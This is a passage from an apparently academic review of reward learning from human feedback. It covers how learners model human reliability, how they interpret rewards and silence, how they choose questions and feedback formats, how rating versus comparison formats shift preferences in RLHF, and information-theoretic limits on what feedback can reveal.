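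Freedman and colleagues advise designers to assume a large choice set, because this makes the errors in the last row less likely. Ananth Jonnavittula and Dylan Losey recommend the opposite in *I Know What You Meant* (2021). They are concerned with people who can't show a robot what they want, for instance because of a disability. A robot that assumes these people could have given any demonstration will copy their limitations, so Jonnavittula and Losey would rather the robot underestimate what people can do. The peanut example supports this advice, since the robot went wrong by adding an option. Freedman and colleagues drew most of their choice sets at random, which they admit is unrealistic, so we can't tell from their averages which error is more common in practice. They also suggest that a robot could look for implausible choices and ask the person which options she had.

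Pairwise comparisons avoid most of this problem because the interface shows both options. This advantage doesn't depend on how reliably people compare them. Some of the problem remains, because a reader who skims the second summary has not really considered it.

### Misjudging how reliable people are

The learner also has to set β. In the earlier example, the learner has two equally likely hypotheses about which summary is better, and the reader is right 75% of the time. One way to score the learner is by its average surprise, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct hypothesis. This is 1 bit before the learner asks the reader.

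| β the learner assumes | Its belief that the reader is right | Average surprise afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the true value | 59% | 0.89 bits |
| The true value | 75% | 0.81 bits |
| Three times the true value | 96% | 1.24 bits |

A learner that trusts a person's answer too little misses some of the information in it. Trusting the answer too much is worse than not asking, because the learner then becomes almost certain of the wrong hypothesis a quarter of the time.

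*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* finds the same asymmetry in simulations with demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. The researchers compared the common default of β = 1 with a value fitted to each format. When people made many mistakes, the default led to much worse results than the fitted value, which did about as well as the true one. When people made few mistakes, the default was too low, but this did little harm. A likely mathematical reason is that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function remains among the best explanations of her answers whatever β the learner assumes. But the probability of a mistaken answer under that function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. The researchers therefore recommend guessing low when β is unknown.

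β can't be inferred from choices alone, so people in the study are given a known reward function and asked to act on it. In the simulations, 20 of these calibration answers per format were enough, five for each of four reward functions. A fitted β also helped when simulated people were short-sighted or fixated on extremes, even though their errors did not follow the model, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen.

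A small study with seven people found the same pattern. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard by giving participants slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from these demonstrations but made no difference for the comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. The calibration is the weak point, because people may be more careful, or more confused, when they act on somebody else's reward function than when they express their own wishes.

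### Rewards as messages about the learner's habits

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on what the learner usually does. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). In the first two rounds, some dogs walked straight through the green squares, some took a detour, and some took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

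| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average response to the first step of the detour |
|---|---|
| Through the green squares | 9.8 |
| Detour | −18.3 |
| Best route | −10.8 |

People rewarded this step when it was an improvement and punished it when it was not. These responses are contradictory for a learner that treats each one as a fixed value for the step.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that it should read them as an estimate of the advantage function instead:

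A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total it can expect if it chooses that first action as usual too. The advantage is therefore how much better or worse the action is than what the learner usually does. If the best route is worth 10, the detour 6 and the route through the green squares 0, then the detour has an advantage of 6 for a dog that usually crosses the green squares and −4 for a dog that usually takes the best route.

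For a dog that always takes the detour, the advantage is zero, yet people gave those dogs an average of −18.3. They may have thought the dogs should have improved by then. The negative average fits the "worse than what I expected" reading better than the advantage function, but under both readings a response only makes sense relative to a baseline.

This difference affects what an algorithm learns from a reward. TAMER, an older algorithm, treats feedback as the value of the last action. In one test, the trainer taught a wheeled robot to stay put when it saw a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed, and the trainer gave it a single reward. The robot then drove forward, because the single reward was smaller than the earlier total and TAMER had lowered its estimate of the value of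 staying. COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues built on the advantage reading, makes an action more likely after any reward. It learned five behaviours on this robot in less than two minutes each. But the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm worked, so this doesn't show how well it would do with ordinary users.

Designers may not have to choose one reading of feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) analyses a variant of COACH under three kinds of feedback: rewards, judgements of whether an action was right, and advantages. The variant converges when trainers give advantage feedback, and the paper extends the analysis to the other two kinds. Convergence only concerns learning from unlimited feedback, so an algorithm that knew which kind it was getting could still learn faster.

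Standard reinforcement learning takes rewards even more literally, as something to collect. Suppose a trainer gives 2 points for each step towards a door and takes away 1 for each step back. A learner that wants as many points as possible should walk back and forth forever, gaining a point each round trip. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked whether people teach as if learners collect rewards or interpret them as comments on their actions. In two experiments with virtual animals, one on isolated actions and one on learning over time, people's feedback fitted the second account better. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, reached the same conclusion. People also seem to interpret punishment as communication when others receive it. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021),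 in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys the message.

### Silence

A trainer's silence also gives the learner information if the learner knows how often she praises and punishes. Suppose she punishes 80% of wrong actions, praises 20% of right ones, and never punishes a right action or praises a wrong one. She is then silent after 80% of right actions and 20% of wrong ones. If right and wrong actions are equally common, an action followed by silence has an 80% chance of being right. A learner that uses this gains an average of 0.64 bits per action, compared with 0.50 bits for one that ignores silence.

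For a trainer with the opposite habits, silence means the action was probably wrong. Sophie's players, who mostly gave praise, may have been closer to this type. A learner that assumes the wrong type misreads every silence. Robert Loftin and others (2015) therefore developed SABL, an algorithm that models how often the trainer gives explicit praise and punishment, and can estimate these habits while it learns.

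COACH, by contrast, doesn't change its behaviour when the trainer is silent. This suits trainers who stop praising an action once the learner has mastered it. MacGlashan and colleagues note that feedback becomes less frequent during training, but that this may be because trainers get tired. A learner can't tell from silence alone whether the trainer is satisfied or has stopped watching.

### Choosing the question

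A learner with a model of the person can also choose what to ask. It calculates how much the answer to each possible question would reduce its uncertainty on average, then asks the question with the largest expected reduction. This expected reduction is the mutual information, H(A) − H(A | W), which is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty about it. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the learner can't predict.

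*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that has to learn how fast to move. Any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second might be right. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 splits the possibilities exactly in half, but she can't tell the two apart. To put numbers on this, suppose a speed loses one unit of value for every metre per second it differs from her ideal, and β is 1.

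| Question | Robot's uncertainty about the answer | Her own uncertainty | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s? | 1 bit | 0.99 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 2 or 8 m/s? | 1 bit | 0.24 bits | 0.76 bits |
| 5 or 50 m/s? | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The last question is the easiest for her, but the robot can already predict her answer. So the formula penalises hard questions among those whose answers the robot can't predict, and it doesn't favour a question just for being easy.

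An earlier method, volume removal, chooses the question expected to eliminate the most candidate reward functions, regardless of how hard it is for the person to answer. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the person the same behaviour twice is a perfect question by this standard. The method worked in practice only because its search usually missed this solution. In their user studies, 15 people taught simulated robots and 12 taught a real one, answering 15 questions from each method in random order. Participants found the questions chosen by information gain easier, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the resulting behaviour. The studies with people didn't include randomly chosen questions. In the simulations, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did, so part of its advantage may be due to volume removal being a weak method to compare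 against.

A learner can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking questions. If it assigns the person's time a value in bits, it should stop once even the best question is expected to yield fewer bits than the time needed to answer it is worth.

Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, which can ask questions in ordinary words. Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, find informative questions by combining a language model with a probabilistic model of the user's answers. Cercola and colleagues (2025) similarly present a method for finding more informative pairs of responses.

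### Choosing the format

If the learner can calculate the expected gain from any answer, it can also compare formats. In *INQUIRE*, Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023) built a robot learner that chooses among demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and simple good-or-bad judgements. At each step, it finds the best question in each format and picks the one with the largest expected gain.

In three of the four simulated tasks, the robot asked for a demonstration first and then mostly for comparisons. In the fourth, which did not allow demonstrations, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections before switching to comparisons. The benefit of switching was clearest when the robot always had to ask from the same starting position, because a second demonstration from there would be almost the same as the first, while the robot could still construct new comparisons.

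Fitzgerald and colleagues also gave each format a cost: 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a good-or-bad judgement. With these costs, the learner asked for more good-or-bad judgements. The learner divides the expected gain by the logarithm of the cost, which makes the differences in cost matter much less. A demonstration has four times the cost of a good-or-bad judgement but needs to be only 1.9 times as informative for the learner to choose it. If the costs were seconds of a person's time, dividing by the cost itself would give bits per second.

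A robot can also use demonstrations to find out what to ask about. If someone always keeps a cup upright but carries it at a different height each time, either the height doesn't matter to her or she wasn't thinking about it. The robot can tell her it is unsure about the height and ask for a demonstration that shows what she wants.

### Good questions from a wrong model

One objection is that the learner makes all these calculations with its own model of the person, which may be wrong. If it is, the learner may choose a poor question, and it will also misread the answer. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the model's accuracy.

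*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* distinguishes between asking for the wrong kind of feedback and misreading the answers. In one simulation, people gave very reliable comparisons (β = 10) and almost random demonstrations (β = 0.1), but the learner assumed a β of 1 for both. It did much worse than a learner with the correct values, mainly because it asked for the wrong kind of feedback. In another case, the learner overestimated people's reliability in every format and did worse mainly because it misread their answers.

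These results cast doubt on the rule of starting with demonstrations. Fitzgerald and colleagues tested their learner only with a simulated teacher that always gave the best available answer, and assumed a β of 20 for every format. When people make many mistakes, comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations even if people are equally reliable at both. A noisy demonstrator chooses almost at random from a huge set of options, most of which reveal little, whereas the learner can pick two informative options for a comparison.

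The person may also draw conclusions from the questions. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) points out that questions that are informative for a robot can seem arbitrary and misleading to the person answering them. For example, a robot might know that the person wants it to avoid a vase, but still ask about two paths that both pass close to the vase, because the paths differ in speed. The person could reasonably think that the robot has learned nothing about the vase and use her answer to try to correct this. The study therefore looks for questions that also reveal what the robot has learned.

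Defenders of active questioning reply that a rough model can be good enough, and people in Bıyık and colleagues' studies preferred the behaviour learned with a standard model. Designers can also reduce the risk by fitting β separately for each format, assuming a low value when they lack data, and offering an "about equal" option so that people don't have to pick at random. In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, this option reduced wrong answers.

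Even with a separate β for each format, the learner models a person as equally reliable about everything she judges in that format. A reader of the bridge summaries may check every date and barely notice the style. A learner that assigns her one average reliability will give too little weight to her feedback on dates and too much to her feedback on style, and this error will affect which question it asks next.

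## The view that the format changes the answer

Psychologists have long argued that people often form a preference while answering a question, and that the question influences which preference they form. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to the training of language models. Methods that model people's mistakes still rely on the assumption that people knew what they wanted before they answered, so the format affects only what their answers reveal. If the psychologists' argument is right, a rating and a comparison may give information about different things, and a designer can't compare the bits each provides as if they measured the same quantity.

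A person's answers in format f express a set of values, v_f. Even unlimited answers in that format reveal v_f at best. Supporters of this view think v_f differs between formats, sometimes enough to change which output ranks first.

### Preference reversals

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments in which people judged pairs of gambles in two ways. One pair was:

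- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The first gamble pays $3.95 on average and the second $3.94. Participants chose the gamble they would rather play. Later they saw each gamble alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Many people chose the safe gamble but asked more for the risky one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students reversed this way on every pair where they had chosen the safe gamble. The opposite reversal was rare, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

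Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic offered an explanation in 1988. They argued that an attribute gets more weight when it resembles the scale on which people answer. A price is in dollars and so is a prize, so people who set a price pay more attention to the prize and less to the chance of winning it. A simple model shows how this can reverse the order. Ignore the small losses, and suppose people value a gamble at

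value = (chance of winning)^a × prize

where a is the weight of the chance relative to the prize.

| Format | Weight a | Safe gamble | Risky gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 1.5 | 3.94 | 3.03 |
| Selling price | 1 | 3.96 | 5.28 |

The order changes when *a* passes 1.26. A learner that sees only choices can estimate the weight people use when choosing. More choices will make that estimate more precise, but they won't reveal the weight people use when setting prices.

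Factors other than resemblance also influence answers. In another of their problems, people chose between two road safety programmes. One cost $55 million a year and would leave 500 casualties, and the other cost $12 million and would leave 570. About two thirds chose the first. Other people saw the same figures with one missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. Only about 4% of their answers implied a preference for the first programme. Tversky and others concluded that choosing favours the attribute people consider most important, perhaps because that attribute gives them a good reason for the choice.

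Both effects are hard to apply to summaries. Readers might give accuracy extra weight in comparisons if they consider it the most important attribute. But a star rating doesn't resemble any attribute of a summary as closely as a price resembles a prize.

### Judging items together or apart

People choosing between gambles see both at once, while people pricing them see one at a time. In 1996, Christopher Hsee tested the effect of this difference while keeping the answer scale the same. He asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the first and $27 for the second. People who saw only one offered an average of $24 for the first or $20 for the second.

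Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000, but everybody knows that a torn cover is bad. An attribute that is hard to judge alone therefore counts for more when people see two items together.

The same thing could happen with the bridge summaries. A reader who sees only the summary with the wrong year, 2012, may not notice the error. If she sees it next to one that gives 2021, she knows at least one is wrong and can check the article. The comparison improves her judgement here, but it could also draw her attention to a difference she would never have noticed or minded, such as ten extra words. Users of an assistant usually read one answer at a time, so separate ratings may predict their satisfaction better than comparisons do. But a wrong date can harm a reader who doesn't notice it, so satisfaction isn't always the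 right target.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for such differences in feedback on language models that are now several generations old. Alpaca-7B, a small model, wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. The researchers collected human feedback in two formats on 500 pairs of responses. Thirteen workers rated single responses from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the two responses in a pair and could call them equal. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the answers of three of them. The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons, so that if one response was rated 5 and the other 4, this counted as a preference for the one rated 5.

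| Result for a pair | Share of 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same response | 27.3% |
| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% |
| One format gives a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats favour opposite responses | 14.2% |

The formats disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people, but according to its tables that figure is for GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that also gave feedback.) In three quarters of these disagreements, only one format produced a tie. Ties are partly a product of the method. If the researchers rounded average ratings to whole numbers here, as they did when they measured agreement between workers, averages of 4.67 and 5.33 both became 5.

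People also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth worker's comparisons against the combined answer of the other three, and the two matched 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side said "equal". By the same scoring, answers in the two formats agree 63.1% of the time. Random answers with the same share of ties would score about 55%, so both figures are only about 8 points above chance. The pattern is similar in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where two people who compared the same machine-generated research ideas gave exactly the same answer 44% of the time but contradicted each other only 10% of the time.

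Much of the 59.4% is therefore probably noise, though perhaps not all of it. Combining three workers' answers should remove some noise. The cross-format figure compares two sets of combined answers, whereas the figure for comparisons alone compares one worker with three. If both formats measured the same thing about equally well, they should have agreed more often than the workers did.

The table also shows that the rating result and the comparison result have little mutual information, about 0.03 bits per pair. Two thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of the same film shared 0.42 bits on MovieLens, although the same person gave both ratings and films differ more than responses from one model. 500 ratings would therefore be a poor substitute for 500 comparisons, whether the mutual information is low because of noise or because of a change in what people value.

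Bansal and colleagues favour the second explanation and suggest that workers attend to different qualities in each format. According to their abstract, people rate dense responses higher but prefer accurate ones when comparing. But in an example they discuss in detail, workers who compared two responses preferred the denser one, while those who rated it marked it down for density. A consistent effect of the format should not reverse like this. Noise would explain why the pairs on which the formats disagreed were closer in quality, and why the workers who compared those pairs disagreed more among themselves.

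A third format comes closer to Hsee's experiment. Bansal and colleagues collected ratings from 1 to 7 for two responses shown together, and the preferences these implied differed from those implied by separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. The scale was the same, so it can't explain the difference. Seeing the responses together might explain it, but so might noise, which can't be ruled out because nobody rated the single responses a second time to see how often those ratings changed.

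### Evaluating the trained models

The choice of format could still affect the trained model. The researchers used feedback from GPT-3.5 to train one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. Alpaca generated 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. People then judged the selected responses against those from DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model, using both ratings and comparisons. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate, with a tie counting as half a win.

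| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared responses | Gain when people rated responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

Training on comparisons looks much better than training on ratings when the evaluator compares responses, but there is no real difference when the evaluator rates them. Switching the evaluation from comparisons to ratings cut the gain from training on comparisons by more than half and barely changed the gain from training on ratings. If ratings were simply a blunter test, both gains should have shrunk by a similar proportion. The pattern also appeared when GPT-3.5 was the judge, and when the researchers converted the training ratings into comparisons.

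The human result is less certain than it looks. With 553 instructions, the standard error of the difference between two win rates is up to about 3 points. The 5.9-point difference between the gains in the first column is about twice that, and the 0.7-point difference in the second column could easily be chance. Still, the result is a reason to evaluate a model in a format other than the one used to collect its training data.

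### Converting between scales

Websites face a simpler version of this problem when they change their rating scale. YouTube replaced five stars with thumbs in 2009 and had to convert its old ratings. The obvious method spaces the levels of each scale evenly between 0 and 1:

converted rating = (position on the scale − 1) / (number of levels − 1)

A fixed formula can convert ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so that three stars out of five become 0.5 and a thumbs-up becomes 1, the same as five stars. Cena, Gena and colleagues (2017), in *How scales influence user rating behaviour in recommender systems*, studied ratings from film websites, a museum guide and an online experiment. They conclude that a fixed formula is not the best way to compare scales with different features, though linear conversions work in some cases. In an earlier experiment that they cite, 40% of the ratings differed considerably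 from the value a proportional conversion would give.

Other evidence is more favourable to conversion. In the MovieLens experiment by Cosley and others, ratings on three scales correlated well with people's original ratings, and the researchers thought a site could let users pick a scale and normalise the results. But people gave higher average ratings with thumbs and with the −3 to 3 scale than with stars. Other studies that Cena and colleagues review also found that ratings rise when the low end of a scale is negative, possibly because −3 looks worse than 1.

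A learner can correct such shifts if it has some ratings of the same items on both scales. It can then estimate, for example, that a 2 on one scale usually corresponds to a 3 on the other, though the correction may differ from person to person. Preference reversals are harder to correct. Any conversion that maps higher ratings on one scale to higher ratings on the other keeps the items in the same order, so it can't account for A ranking above B in one format and below it in another. To correct a reversal, the learner needs information about which attributes of A and B gained or lost weight when the format changed.

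### Outcomes or decisions

Even within pairwise comparison, people may answer different questions. The usual model for comparing clips of behaviour assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the total reward collected during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by regret, the amount of achievable reward that the behaviour gave up. When actions have predictable results,

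regret = V*(start) − (reward during the clip + V*(end))

where V* is the most reward the robot could still collect from a given position.

Suppose a robot loses one point per step and starts five steps from its goal, so V*(start) is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Most people would presumably prefer the first clip. Regret resembles the advantage function in COACH, except that its baseline is the best possible behaviour rather than the learner's usual behaviour.

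When chance is involved, the two readings can conflict more sharply. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has a good outcome but is usually a bad decision. For such cases, Knox and colleagues define regret by the expected result of each action, so luck doesn't count.

They collected comparisons from people in a simulated delivery task and found that regret predicted the answers better than partial return did. Learning with the regret model also produced behaviour that fitted the task better. They proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one, while comparisons based on partial return do not always. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that many projects still interpret real human comparisons as judgements of partial return.

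Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, and that training or the interface can steer them towards one. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* by trying to get people to answer as the learner's model assumes, rather than fitting the model to people. Participants first learned how the delivery game awards points, then compared paths. One group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", another answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Other groups saw the calculated partial return or regret of each path, or learned to work it out themselves.

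| What the researchers changed | Participants in the changed group | Shift towards outcomes | Shift towards decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the calculated figure | 39 or 43 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |
| Trained people to use it | 10 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |
| Trained people, then gave them a different game | 10 | p < 0.01 | No clear shift |
| Changed only the question | 9 | p < 0.05 | Not significant |

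Here p is the probability of a shift at least this large if the change had no effect, so the table shows how strong the evidence is that people's answers shifted, not the size of the shift. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the effect of the question alone as relatively small. The effect is also hard to predict. In a further experiment with random teleportation, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the points collected and where the vehicle ended up, but the answers moved significantly towards decision quality instead.

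Getting people to follow the learner's model did not always help the learner. When participants had learned to judge outcomes in the same game, the partial return model predicted their answers better, but the reward functions learned from those answers were comparatively poor. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the reward function with that model, since answers can fit its assumptions and still contain too little information to determine the function.

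### Better communication or a different preference

One can see these interventions as better communication. A learner that treats feedback as a judgement of outcomes will misinterpret a person who judges decisions, and a clearer question prevents this. This description is reasonable for the experiments, because the researchers had taught everyone the same reward function. Participants therefore had no wishes of their own for the interventions to replace, and the researchers could check the answers against the points the game awards.

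Outside the laboratory, nobody has such a list of points. Suppose a developer asks a reader which summary is "more informative" because the reward model works well with that criterion. If she wanted a short, readable summary, she can answer honestly and still train the model towards something she doesn't want, because she is judging by the developer's preference instead of her own. The developer could check for this by showing her the resulting summaries and asking, in a different format, whether they are what she wanted.

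Asking about both outcomes and decisions may be better than choosing one question. In the lottery ticket example, an answer about outcomes shows that winning is better than losing, and an answer about decisions shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer and telling the learner which is which. The learner could then use the differences between formats as information, but if it pools the answers as one kind of comparison, those differences will appear only as contradictions.

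### The case for stable values

Critics of this view reply that people have fairly stable values and that each format adds a bias, which a good model can estimate. Some of these biases are well known. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites studies showing that people prefer responses that agree with them and judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are. A developer can measure the second bias by checking the responses' facts, then correct for it.

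An experiment in Ellis and Huang's *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) fits this reply. People conveyed their preferences to an AI agent more effectively through choices than through written prompts, and as few as two choices were as predictive as a prompt. This was mostly because people had difficulty putting their preferences into words, which suggests that the preferences existed and the prompts expressed them badly. But if success is measured by how well the agent predicts further choices, choices have the same advantage that training on comparisons had when people evaluated by comparison.

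Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer noise models could account for much of the inconsistency. They agree that a learner can treat picking A over B in 75% of contexts as a weak preference. But they object that such models treat an unstable preference and no preference as the same kind of noise. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, one person rated the reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. It is hard to believe that her values changed, or that she had much of a preference about the greeting.

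They also argue that inconsistent people give systematically different ratings. In a second dataset, people with above-average inconsistency rated prompts 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. This is weaker evidence against noise models than it seems. Someone who answers at random averages about 50, so if careful raters put most of the prompts above 50, random answers alone would lower the average. A model that allows for random answers, like the one Christiano and others used for comparisons, can account for this.

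A more basic difficulty remains even with unlimited data. Suppose a person's values in format f are her stable values v plus a bias b_f:

v_f(x) = v(x) + b_f(x)

A learner can at best estimate v + b_rating from ratings and v + b_comparison from comparisons. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference between the biases but not the size of either, because adding any amount to v and subtracting it from both biases leaves every predicted answer unchanged. Somebody has to decide which format is right or find an outside standard before the learner can correct the bias. The article being summarized provides that standard for a date in a summary, but there may be none for how much a reader should mind dull prose.

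### Separating format effects from noise

A good test would have the same people judge the same outputs at least twice in each format, with enough time in between to forget their answers. The difference between formats only matters if it exceeds the difference between two rounds in the same format. Charles Spearman's correction for unreliable measurements, from 1904, expresses this in one number:

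corrected correlation = r_RC / √(r_RR × r_CC)

Here r_RC is the correlation between ratings and comparisons, r_RR is the correlation between two rounds of ratings, and r_CC is the same for comparisons. Suppose r_RR is 0.6 and r_CC is 0.7. If r_RC is 0.62, the corrected value is 0.96, and the two formats measure nearly the same thing. If r_RC is 0.40, the corrected value is 0.62, and noise can't explain the gap. The test should also include ratings of outputs shown together, to separate the effect of the scale from the effect of seeing both outputs at once.

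No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done all this with people judging language-model outputs. Ghafouri and colleagues have repeated answers, but only as ratings. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, but its judges are language models. For each of 650 questions, each judge compared six answers in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and also scored the answers directly. The easy set has answers from six models of different ability, and the hard set has six answers from the same model.

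| Judge and set | Comparison changed when the order was reversed | Score and comparison disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, easy | 7.2% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5 Chat, easy | 14.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard | 25.0% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 Chat, hard | 43.6% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hard | 57.3% | 59.7% |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the disagreement between formats is far larger than the instability within comparisons, which suggests that the format has a real effect. For Llama, the two figures are almost the same. The scores may also be unstable, and tied scores would inflate the last column, especially on the hard set, where the answers are similar. Without repeated scoring, one can't tell how much of the gap is due to unstable scores or to ties.

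Feng and colleagues also had 20 graduate students compare answers to 50 questions from each set. The judgements changed with the order of the answers in 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. A different student judged each order, so these figures mix one person's inconsistency with differences between people. The students did not score the answers separately.

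## Whether more answers can make up for a narrow format

A developer who can't improve a format can usually still collect more answers in it. This helps when the format is slow, meaning each answer conveys little, because the answers add up. If each reader picks the worse of two summaries 25% of the time and readers err independently, the majority of eleven readers picks it only 3% of the time. More answers can't help distinguish two possibilities when the format is blind, meaning it produces the same answers whichever one is true.

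Suppose W₁ and W₂ are two accounts of what people want, and both predict the same probability for every answer to every question the format allows. By Bayes' rule,

P(W₁ | answers) / P(W₂ | answers) = P(W₁) / P(W₂)

however many answers arrive. The difference between W₁ and W₂ is then not identifiable in that format. The condition covers every question, and this makes blindness rarer than it looks. One thumbs-down can't separate a wrong date from clumsy prose, but thumbs on many different summaries can, because some have only one of the two faults.

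### How many answers a slow format needs

Fano's inequality, which the information theorist Robert Fano proved in the early 1950s, limits how well anyone can guess from limited information. If there are M equally likely targets and the answers provide I bits about which one is right, then

probability of error ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 possible targets, there are ten bits of uncertainty. If each answer carries one bit, the error after one answer is at least 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Nine independent answers about the same target can provide nine bits, which lowers the bound to zero.

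| Yes-or-no answers about one target | Fano's bound on the error | Lowest error actually possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 40% | 96.9% |
| 9 | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

The last column assumes a person who makes no mistakes and questions that each halve the remaining targets. It shows that Fano's bound is loose. After nine answers two targets remain, and the learner has to pick one at random. A tenth answer identifies the target. The questions also have to differ, since asking a reliable person the same question nine times yields only one bit.

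Errors in the answers increase the number of comparisons needed but don't change the conclusion. A comparison by someone who is right 75% of the time conveys 0.19 bits, so conveying ten bits takes at least 53 comparisons. At 60% accuracy, it takes at least 344.

### Three claims of a permanent floor

Several recent theoretical preprints argue that human feedback leaves an error that no amount of data can remove. Whether this is true depends on how many answers their proofs allow per target.

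Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models feedback as the familiar chain from wants to judgement to signal. Let C be the number of bits that one signal can carry along this chain, and L the smallest loss from acting on the wrong target. Cao applies Fano's inequality and gets

average loss ≥ L × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M)

The number of labels doesn't appear in this formula, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot cross the floor.

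The number is missing because, in the proof's definition of the task, the learner sees one signal and must act on the target behind it. When the paper later considers a dataset of m samples, each sample has its own, independently drawn target. This is like asking a thousand readers one question each when every reader wants a different kind of summary. The thousandth reader's answer can't help with the first reader's summary, so collecting more answers doesn't lower the floor.

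RLHF normally fits one reward function to all the comparisons. If that function is the target, m answers can provide up to m × C bits about it, and the same inequality gives

average loss ≥ L × (1 − (m × C + 1) / log₂ M)

This floor reaches zero once m is at least (log₂ M − 1) / C, which is nine answers in the example above. So the theorem is correct for a learner that gets one signal per target, such as an assistant that has to guess a new user's wishes from a single click, but it doesn't support the general claim about adding labels. Cao is right that more complicated wishes need more information, but a developer can supply it with more answers per target or a richer format.

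*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) presents several such floors. The main theorem states that a learner trained only on human signals will always have some error. But it assumes that whatever best fits the human signals falls short on the real task by a positive amount, which is nearly the conclusion itself. A second theorem limits the learner to the information in one signal per target, so it has the same gap as Cao's.

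Biased feedback does not always lead to a worse result. If people overrate the best summary and judge the others correctly, the learner still picks the best summary. Another paper's claim is therefore false as it stands. It states that optimising for human feedback must give a worse result if the feedback differs at all from the true goal in a way that varies between behaviours.

One result in the paper does describe a blind format, in which people give exactly the same signals whichever of two answers is correct. A learner then can't tell which is correct, and if the first is correct with probability p, the learner's error is at least the smaller of p and 1 − p. Rodriguez Dominguez also shows that other sources, such as retrieved documents or the results of running a program, can lower or remove this minimum error.

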